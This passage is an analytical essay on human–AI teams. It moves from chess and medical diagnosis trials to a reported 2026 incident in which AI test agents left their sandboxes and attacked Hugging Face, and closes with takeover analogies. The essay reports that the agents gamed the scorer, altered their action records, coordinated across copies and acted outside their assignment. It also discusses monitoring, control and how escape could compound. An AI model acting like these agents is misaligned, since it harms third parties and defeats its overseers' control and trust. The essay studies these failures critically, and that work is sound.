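A capable tool can do more damage than a weak one when its task is badly specified. American hospitals chose patients for extra care using an algorithm trained to predict medical costs as a stand-in for illness. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it underestimated how sick Black patients were, because the health system had spent less on them. More accurate predictions of cost would not have solved the problem.

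A tool's results are harder to judge when the tool is better than its user. When a beginner and a chess engine disagree about a move, the beginner can't tell whether the engine has blundered or seen something deeper. People may also lose skills they no longer practise. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that Polish doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22% of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI use may have caused part of the fall.

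Whether people can stop a machine in time depends on how fast it acts. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market and lost the firm about $440 million in 45 minutes. The software wasn't intelligent, but it traded faster than the staff could work out what was wrong. Wiener compared this kind of failure to ataxia, in which patients have healthy muscles but can't stand up because they can't feel where their limbs are. Similarly, an off switch is useless to people who don't know when to press it.

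Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the term "capability-control gap" for the difference between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. They admit that there is no agreed measure of capability or control, and that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is already inadequate. But experiments can measure part of the gap by testing how well people judge the answers of a system that is better than they are.

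### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess is useful for studying judgement because the other requirements are easy to meet. Everyone agrees what counts as winning, and in a slow game the player has several minutes to reject a computer's suggestion.

Wiener reported that some of his friends expected computers to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years. They were right, since a machine called Belle earned the American master title in 1983. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov then promoted a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer.

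In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. One competitor was Hydra, a specialised chess computer that beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams that June by five and a half points to a half. Teams of people and computers still did better than Hydra in the tournament, and Kasparov later wrote that it was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and beat teams that included grandmasters.

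Cramton and Stephen were weaker at chess than their programs. They won by comparing the suggestions of several programs, studying positions where these disagreed more closely, and knowing which program was most reliable in which kind of position. Programs of the time calculated short sequences of moves very well but were often wrong about slow plans whose benefits came much later. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good way of working with computers could beat strong players with a worse one. For years afterwards, people cited the tournament as evidence that human-computer teams would remain better than computers alone.

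The engines then lost many of the faults that had made people useful. AlphaZero, which appeared in 2017, was especially good at long-term plans. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a free engine, added a neural network that judges positions. Lists of engine ratings now put the best programs above 3,500, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The rating system predicts the weaker side's average score from the difference. With a gap of 600 points, the prediction is

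1 ÷ (1 + 10^(600/400)) ≈ 0.03

so Carlsen could expect about 3 points from 100 games. The two scales are only roughly comparable, because engines get their ratings mostly by playing one another, but nobody doubts which side is stronger. A player who rejects such an engine's move is nearly always making a mistake.

People can still occasionally help a chess engine, for example by recognising a blocked position in which neither side can make progress. In official correspondence chess, players may use engines and think for days about a move, and most top-level games now end in draws. These draws don't quite prove that the players contribute nothing, because perfect chess is probably a draw and there may be little left for either people or engines to improve.

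Most work has no such ceiling, so people might remain useful in other fields for longer than they did in chess. But the success of 2005 depended on specific faults in the programs, which developers then fixed. Anyone who expects doctors or lawyers to keep adding to what AI can do should be able to explain what these professionals will add and why developers won't be able to make it unnecessary.

### What experiments had found by 2024

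*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

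On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments used almost the same design for different tasks. In identifying fake hotel reviews, an AI system was 73% accurate, people working alone were 55% accurate, and people using the AI were 69% accurate. For bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust a machine. The experiments did not test this hypothesis, but both results fit it.

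These results may make human-AI combinations look slightly worse than they are in practice. An employer often doesn't know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better, so they can't always choose the better one. Also, about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. In the few tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, combinations did a little better than the better of the two alone, though the difference could have been due to chance.

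The best-known example comes from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

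Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The statistical uncertainty ran from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8, so a modest benefit is still possible. But the doctors in this trial gained almost nothing from GPT-4, even though it scored 92% working alone.

The comparison somewhat favored GPT-4 because researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave it, while the doctors had to write their own. Over half of the doctors used such systems less than once a month or had hardly tried them. GPT-4's score came from only three attempts at each of the six cases. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out, the trial didn't test why the doctors failed to benefit. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

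### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Newer trials have found much clearer benefits for doctors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether it would help to have a version of GPT-4 make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's and comment on where the two disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% without AI. The 75% came from the second group's answers before they consulted the AI, so some of that group's improvement may have come from taking another look.

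The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it seemed. It was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view, but its answers showed signs of being influenced by that view. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may therefore be seeing their own opinion repeated.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 as an aid for diagnosing difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, could suggest up to three diagnoses per case. They included the correct one in 37% of cases without AI and 58% with it. The doctors without AI had no other reference sources either, so the benefit in a real clinic would probably be smaller.

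| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The first two trials graded doctors' reasoning, while the kidney trial counted correct diagnoses, so the rows can't be compared directly. In Everett et al., the score for AI alone is 90% in the summary and 87% in the results, and neither figure differs significantly from the scores of doctors using it. Still, AI alone had the highest score in every trial, above even the doctors who used it.

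The kidney trial shows most clearly how this happened. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 then suggested the right diagnosis, the doctor corrected the answer in only 85 of 178 cases. Doctors were much better at resisting bad advice, and changed only one of 69 correct answers to a wrong one after an incorrect suggestion.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists had the opposite problem. When they saw a wrong suggestion that supposedly came from AI, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Doctors need to know when to trust AI, because telling them to trust it more might have helped in the kidney trial but done serious harm in the mammogram study.

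Training may help with that. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which doctors took a course on using AI before the test. They scored 71% with a language model, compared with 43% for doctors without one. The format of the AI's advice also had a large effect on radiological diagnosis in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), although neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly helped.

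The pattern is similar outside medicine. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier work for generative AI, using 420 newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual ones. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, so the researchers also had to judge an AI's work. They checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and used a model from a different company to check more.

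But AI isn't always better than doctors. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. According to Bentegeac and colleagues' summary, language models did better than people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. In most of the trials described here, the researchers gave the AI a tidy written case. A doctor had already talked to the patient, examined them and decided which facts to record, so people had done much of the work of specifying the task.

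### The arithmetic of overriding

A person can reduce a system's accuracy even if they are good at noticing its mistakes. Suppose a system gives 100 answers and gets 90 right. Its user overrides 20 of them, including 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 12 right ones. If only 6 of the user's 20 replacements are right, the number of correct answers falls from 90 to 84.

In general, if *a* is the system's accuracy, *o* the share of answers the user overrides, *s* the system's accuracy on those answers and *u* the user's accuracy on them, then

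joint accuracy = *a* + *o* × (*u* − *s*) = 0.90 + 0.20 × (0.30 − 0.60) = 0.84

Overriding helps only if *u* is greater than *s*, even when the user chooses answers on which the system is unusually weak. This user chose very well. The 20 overridden answers included 8 of the system's 10 mistakes, and the system was right in 60% of the overridden cases, compared with 97.5% of the rest. But the user also rejected 12 correct answers, and the replacements weren't good enough to make up for this.

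The user's overrides can reduce accuracy by more as the system improves. Suppose a newer version gets 99 of 100 answers right, and the user is as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still reject 80% of the wrong answers and about 13% of the right ones, but only one answer is now wrong. They override 14 answers, of which about 13 were correct. If 30% of their replacements are right, joint accuracy is 90%, which is 9 percentage points below the system's accuracy alone. With the earlier version, the gap was 6 points.

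| | System alone | Answers overridden | System right on those | User right on those | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 90% | 20% | 60% | 30% | 84% |
| **Better system, same user** | 99% | 14% | 94% | 30% | 90% |
| **Original system, better user** | 90% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 93% |

The user in the bottom row overrides the system half as often, mostly when it is wrong and usually with a better answer. Bird experts may be like this, unlike people who detect fake hotel reviews barely better than chance.

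This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is often wrong. A hospital might reasonably accept several extra minor errors if a doctor's review prevents one fatal overdose. But that is an argument for letting the doctor block a few dangerous actions, rather than reconsider every answer. The doctor must also recognise the overdose, and someone who sees 99 good answers for every bad one may stop looking carefully.

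People can also contribute without overriding the AI. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They warn that this comparison was exploratory and doesn't establish cause and effect. Still, it suggests that a doctor may add more by examining the patient and discussing treatment than by second-guessing a diagnosis the AI is better at making.

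### When checking is easier than producing

The main reply to Wiener is that a user doesn't need to be as good as the tool to judge its work. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If checking an answer is much easier than producing it, a person can safely use a system far more capable than they are.

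In mathematics, for example, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October 2026 that were written by a model it had not released, and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small, well-tested program confirms that each step follows from the rules, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof or understand how the proof was found.

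A reliable check also helps the user decide when to override the tool. With a perfect check, the user would keep all 90 correct answers and reconsider only the 10 wrong ones. If they could solve 30% of those, joint accuracy would rise to 93%. Even a user who couldn't solve any would know which answers to discard.

Lean still requires human judgement, because someone has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they care about. A small slip in a definition can make the statement true for a trivial reason, for example because it describes a kind of object that doesn't exist. The computer would then verify a correct proof of the wrong theorem, which is a form of Wiener's worry about purposes. But reading a statement and its definitions is usually far easier than checking hundreds of pages of argument.

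Many of the manuscripts have no formal proofs, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these results could contain errors. Mathematicians will have to read these manuscripts in the usual way, but a model can write papers much faster than people can referee them.

### Work that lacks a reliable check

Software can be partly checked. Programmers can run tests in seconds, but the tests cover only the situations someone thought to include, so a program may pass them all and still contain a security flaw. Engineers can prove that some small, critical programs meet a precise specification, but most software has no such specification.

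A diagnosis is harder to check than a chess move. A biopsy can settle some cases, but others become clear only after months, and a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway. Doctors often have to act before they can confirm a diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify. Doctors may therefore rely on AI most when they have little evidence that it is right.

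Advice on economic policy, military strategy and research funding is harder still to judge. The results take years, many other things change in the meantime, and people disagree about what would count as success. An AI adviser might give much better advice than any official could, but the official would have trouble telling it from advice that was merely persuasive. A good record on earlier decisions would help only if the new ones were similar and someone had honestly counted the failures.

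Some decisions also make it harder to collect the evidence needed to judge them. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications can see which borrowers fail to repay, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them, at the cost of some bad loans. But a hospital can't withhold treatment from a random sample of patients who seem seriously ill to find out whether its AI was right about them.

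## AI agents in 2026: when the tool acts outside its instructions

A doctor can ignore a bad diagnosis from an AI, but AI agents act on their own conclusions. In July 2026, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to.

### What the agents did in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to reach a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, a closed test environment.

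The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw didn't actually offer a way in. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across traces of other agents. On 8 July one of them started a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

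Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the hidden data for any task without using the flaw. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the data, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, and the agents could have submitted the data and passed.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort on 11 July. METR concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scoring system worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

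Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, at the risk of failing, to get information for the others. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. But Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, says that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to get past the automatic scorer.

These findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could cover, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators spent six days at the company and had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, though they call these agents "often-unreliable". They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or the earlier message boards that, according to OpenAI, its agents had been using in training since May.

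Similar incidents happened at other companies and at other times. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The UK's AI Security Institute published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in cyber tests. In September it reported on GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with OpenAI's safety filters for hacking switched off. Astra completed an attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training.

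### A harm that nobody chose

OpenAI was testing how dangerous its models were, which is one of the better reasons for letting an AI system hack. No criminal had obtained the models, and nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Because no person chose the break-in, it was neither a good nor a bad use of the technology.

This fits poorly with the dual-use argument, which treats harm as something people with bad intentions do with a tool. The usual precautions against misuse would not have protected Hugging Face.

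Someone who likes the comparison with hammers could reply that people made many choices here. OpenAI chose to build a very persistent model, set thousands of copies to work on hacking, and relied on barriers that failed. OpenAI can therefore be responsible for a harm it didn't choose, much as a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

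Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that companies describe AI as autonomous and hard to control when the harm is spectacular, but as a mere tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane and easy to trace. She calls this "responsibility laundering". The dual-use argument can serve the same purpose, since it directs attention to the user even when the only user was the developer.

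### Was it an ordinary accident?

Engineers have long known that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because its software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The legs were supposed to unfold, and the software was supposed to shut off the engines when it detected a landing.

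Some safety engineers treat accidents as failures of control rather than of parts. Using an approach called STAMP, they ask what limits a system had to stay within, who was enforcing them, and what information those people had about whether the limits were holding. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies this approach to AI.

The July incident fits Wiener's 1960 warning about operators who learn too late what their machines are doing. The agents were supposed to stay in their sandboxes and attack only their assigned programs, but OpenAI's barriers didn't enforce either limit. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

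But the STAMP study covers a simple kind of system in everyday operation, and leaves systems with several AI agents for later work. Numbers make a large difference. Suppose that 1,200 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in their sandbox, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

Suppose, with invented figures, that a thousand agents could try to escape. If they can't communicate, the expected number of escapes is 1.2. If the first to succeed can tell all the others how, it is about 840. Someone who had tested a single agent 100 times beforehand would probably have seen no escapes. People can therefore learn little from a safe-looking test of one agent about what a thousand agents will do if they can share discoveries.

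The agents also looked for ways around obstacles, which a leak in a faulty engine doesn't do. When they found their tasks impossible, they tried to change the program they were attacking, the scoring system and the records. Engineers often add several barriers because they are unlikely to all fail at once. That reasoning is much weaker when an agent is searching for the combination of weaknesses that will let it through.

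The French philosopher Paul Virilio thought that each invention brings its own kind of accident. He wrote that "to invent the sailing ship or steamer is to invent the shipwreck" (quoted by kolaking in *How a French philosopher’s warnings about speed and power*). He also thought people could learn to anticipate such accidents. On his view, what happened in July was ordinary in that new technologies always fail, but the way these agents failed was new.

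### The Morris worm and "normal accidents"

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the incident with the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He meant it to measure the size of the network, but it slowed about 6,000 machines to a halt, a tenth of the internet by a common estimate. A Cornell commission concluded that he probably hadn't intended this but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences.

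Researchers who mostly didn't know each other stopped the worm by working through the night. Five weeks later the government announced a permanent Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which began with four part-time workers. The foundation's essay calls incidents like this a gift, because they expose weaknesses before a real enemy does. But it says CERT and its successors took about fifteen years to build a working international network, and that there is less time now.

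The two incidents are most alike in the response, since Hugging Face, like the victims in 1988, didn't know who was attacking it. Their causes are less alike. Morris's worm normally checked whether a machine already had a copy, but he programmed it to install another copy anyway one time in seven, which was far too often. The worm did exactly what he had written, and it had only a few fixed ways of getting into a computer, so administrators could stop it by closing them. Nobody wrote the agents' plan the way Morris wrote the worm's instructions, and agents that find one route closed may find another.

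Morris had also chosen to enter other people's computers. A US appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant to gain access without permission, even if he had not meant to do damage. In July 2026, by contrast, no person intended the access.

The phrase "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it in 1984 for accidents in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and where trouble spreads before anyone can step in. He thought such systems would sometimes fail however well people ran them. This idea is less reassuring than the essay makes it sound, because Perrow concluded, as the essay admits, that societies might have to redesign some technologies or give them up. He wanted to abandon nuclear power.

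It is also doubtful that the July incident was a normal accident in his sense. Kapoor and Narayanan say known methods would have prevented it. If they are right, better management would have been enough to prevent it, although it might not be enough for future systems.

### Bad security or bad alignment?

Many cybersecurity specialists blame poor security. They say OpenAI failed to take basic precautions, and they don't think the break-in showed a new level of hacking skill. AI safety researchers more often see a failure of alignment, meaning the system didn't reliably pursue what its developers intended. They expect this problem to get harder if agents learn to conceal their reasoning.

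Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, puts the security view bluntly. He says the agents weren't properly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server, and that journalists repeated AI companies' advertising when they wrote about rogue agents and civilisations. He is right that METR couldn't examine the restrictions, which leaves a large gap in the public record. But he also says the agents coordinated because they had instructions to, whereas METR found that OpenAI meant to keep them fully isolated from one another.

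Poor security and poor alignment can both contribute to the same incident. A better sandbox would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but they would also have stayed away if they had stopped once they noticed that the attack was outside their task. The practical disagreement is about which safeguard a company can rely on as its models improve.

The evidence of misalignment is real but easy to exaggerate. In The Indian Express's summary, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the agents were still trying to complete their assigned tasks, that people could intervene, and that the agents showed little sign of having lasting goals of their own. The agents that gave up their own runs to help the others are a partial exception, since helping the group could keep them from completing their assigned tasks. Their behavior could be a by-product of how OpenAI trained the models, and it doesn't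 show that they cared about one another.

The researcher Eryk Salvaggio, also cited by The Indian Express, warns that words such as "scheming" imply intentions that the behaviour may not establish. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* uses "scheming" and "deception", but places the incidents at only Level 2 on a 0-to-4 scale of loss of control. The institute's *Q&A* explains that people can still reverse a failure at Level 3 but may start to lose that ability at Level 4.

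Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that agents act of their own volition, but says software doesn't need autonomy to do terrible damage. Whether the agents have volition matters very little to the victim, since Hugging Face would have had to make the same repairs either way.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor called AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of" and said this would not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In a September 2026 essay, they admitted three mistakes.

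They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, which slow diffusion does not prevent. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they had underplayed "jaggedness", AI's tendency to be far better at some tasks than at others, so its rapid improvement at hacking surprised them.

They now consider controlling agents an unsolved problem. They use "control" to mean external measures, such as sandboxes, access limits, monitoring and the ability to shut a system down, that are meant to work even if the agent misbehaves. They don't think companies can simply apply thirty-year-old security methods. They want research on better methods, usable tools based on existing methods, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They expect extra money to do more good if spent on control than on alignment, and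 are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI's abilities.

They still reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and prefer to identify particular dangers and build defences against each. They think hacking is urgent because agents can do it by themselves and because better agents could plausibly give attackers an advantage over defenders. They want similar work on biological and military risks. People can start on this work without first agreeing about superintelligence, but it protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of. Few people would have listed an agent's confused attempt to pass a hacking test among the threats to Hugging Face.

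Kapoor and Narayanan think their continuity hypothesis, which predicts that small failures will give warning before large ones, has held up best. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was fierce, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit AI safety campaigners with keeping up the pressure.

### How much warning do small failures give?

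The incident supports part of the hypothesis, because a fairly harmless break-in did come before any disaster. It is weaker evidence that agents are bad at hiding, as any incidents they concealed well would be missing from the public record. Greenblatt's finding weakens that evidence further, since if agents were rarely trying to deceive people, their failure to do so doesn't show much about how well they could.

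A warning also has to come early enough. The AI Futures Project had already objected to arguments from gradual progress by pointing out that the face of Mount Everest is continuous, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Suppose a disaster requires agents eight times as capable, on some scale, as those that cause the first noticeable failure, which is three doublings. If capability doubles every two years, people have six years to act on the warning. If it doubles every four months, they have one year, even though progress is equally continuous in both cases.

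Some people close to the incident think there is little time to respond. Amodei wrote that a slightly more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within "6 to 12 months", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called July a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". These forecasts are untested and come from people who were already worried about AI. Even if they are not exactly right, they cause a problem for the continuity hypothesis, because after the Morris worm it took five weeks to announce a response team and many years to build a network of them.

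### Can control work without alignment?

The AI Futures Project disputes several theses, including "control (without alignment)". It wrote before the July incident and based its objection on a forecast of rapid self-improvement, which it expects to overturn any calculation about what AI can't do. Anyone who accepts that forecast has good reason to distrust control, because a sandbox is safe only if its designers know roughly what the system inside can't do. In July, the designers were wrong about what systems well short of superintelligence couldn't do.

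Control also depends on AI already. The investigators used AI agents because no team of people could have read 70,000 messages and more than a thousand long transcripts in a few days. A company monitoring its agents in real time is even less able to rely on people. But if the monitoring system is a similar model with similar faults, it may miss the behaviour it is supposed to report. So a company that relies on control still needs at least some AI systems it can trust.

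Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably answer that alignment without control is no safer. Companies can't yet confirm that a model is aligned, but they can test a sandbox by attacking it. Kapoor and Narayanan don't propose abandoning alignment research, but they think more effort would help most in control. They are probably right for the next few years, since known precautions would have stopped the most serious incident of 2026.

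It is much less clear that control can keep up after that. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, wants AI monitors and well-aligned models to stay ahead of misaligned ones, but thinks companies will fail on their current path. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, even this plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Supporters of control therefore have some reason to want slower development too, at least until the methods catch up.

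### What evidence would separate the views?

Several findings would help to settle the disagreement:

| Finding | What it would support |
|---|---|
| More capable agents stay inside well-built sandboxes | Security was the main problem, and control can keep up |
| Agents repeatedly get past serious controls, or resist attempts to stop them | Control is not enough, and the case for slowing down is stronger |
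| Changing the training removes the behaviour, even in new situations | Alignment failed for a reason that developers can fix |
| Companies with excellent security still have such accidents | Perrow's account of normal accidents applies |
| Companies detect incidents earlier, while they are still minor | The continuity hypothesis |

The UK institute's results for Astra are better evidence about alignment than about control. A newer model went outside its assignment more often than an older one, so OpenAI's training evidently hadn't removed the tendency. But the targets were simulated and OpenAI's filters were off, so the results don't show that Astra could defeat a company's full defences. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

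Investigators could learn more from the July incident itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks they would need to run the same models in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also need to search the training data for earlier cases of the behaviour, to see how often it had occurred. They could then remove parts of the training data and check whether the behaviour changed, which is the most direct way to find out where it came from.

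OpenAI would have to allow all of this. It gave METR and Redwood more access than most companies give outsiders, but it decided which questions they could study. A commenter on the forum version of their report asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes without letting airlines choose which days it examines. The commenter also suggested making this access compulsory for serious incidents.

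## Gorillas, conquered peoples and corporations: comparing AI with more capable agents

A hammer has no goals, so comparing AI with one leaves out harms that no person chose, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Writers who think this omission is serious look for precedents among agents, such as animals, people and organisations, which pursue goals and choose their own means. They ask what usually happens to the weaker side when a more capable agent appears.

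### From Butler to Yudkowsky and Soares

The idea is older than computers. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler argued that machines were evolving, and that people did the selecting each time they built a better model. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would probably treat people kindly, because they would need people to maintain them. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, though readers still disagree about how serious he was.

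The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned Butler in a talk in Manchester in 1951. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage. In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, called an ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

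Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers have no way to meet that condition. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction. Butler, Turing and Good set no deadline that has passed, so the failed prophecies that Landau-Taylor collected are weak evidence against them, though a sceptic could group all four predictions with those failures.

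### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do. Russell infers that if people build machines much more intelligent than themselves, human survival may come to depend on what the machines do.

The comparison works only if AI is far better than people at achieving its goals and those goals take little account of human needs. People cut down forests for farms and mines and hunted gorillas for meat. They seldom wanted to wipe gorillas out, but the gorillas could not stop the clearing or the hunting.

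A large gap in intelligence isn't enough to produce this result. People have fought rats for centuries, mostly without success. Rats breed fast and live on what people throw away, while gorillas breed slowly and need land that people want. So Russell's conclusion also depends on whether AI systems would compete with people for something people need.

The gorillas' recent history is better evidence of dependence on a more capable species than of extinction. Surveys of the Virunga mountains in central Africa counted about 250 mountain gorillas in 1981 and about 600 in 2016. The population grew because governments and charities had decided to protect it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people might live on, even comfortably, but could never regain any real influence over the future. The gorillas' situation resembles disempowerment. Anyone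 who predicts extinction also has to explain why nobody would survive, since people live all over the world and some might adapt even to a terrible disaster.

The main difference is that gorillas did not design people. Russell himself uses this difference. He wants developers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to ask permission and let people switch them off.

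### Cortés and his allies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests in a 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, to argue that an AI takeover would not require overwhelming superiority. He disputed the common argument that an AI system would need godlike powers to defeat the rest of the world combined because it would start in one laboratory with few resources.

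His counterexamples are Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, and Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. The conquerors had better weapons than their opponents but were not invincible. Their guns were slow to reload, many Spaniards swapped metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and Cortés was nearly wiped out more than once.

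Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. A conqueror defeats one rival, recruits allies on the strength of that victory, and uses them against the next. Suppose a newcomer with a strength of 1.2 faces ten rivals with a strength of 1 each, and absorbs half the strength of every rival it defeats. After *k* victories,

newcomer = 1.2 + 0.5*k*, remaining rivals = 10 − *k*

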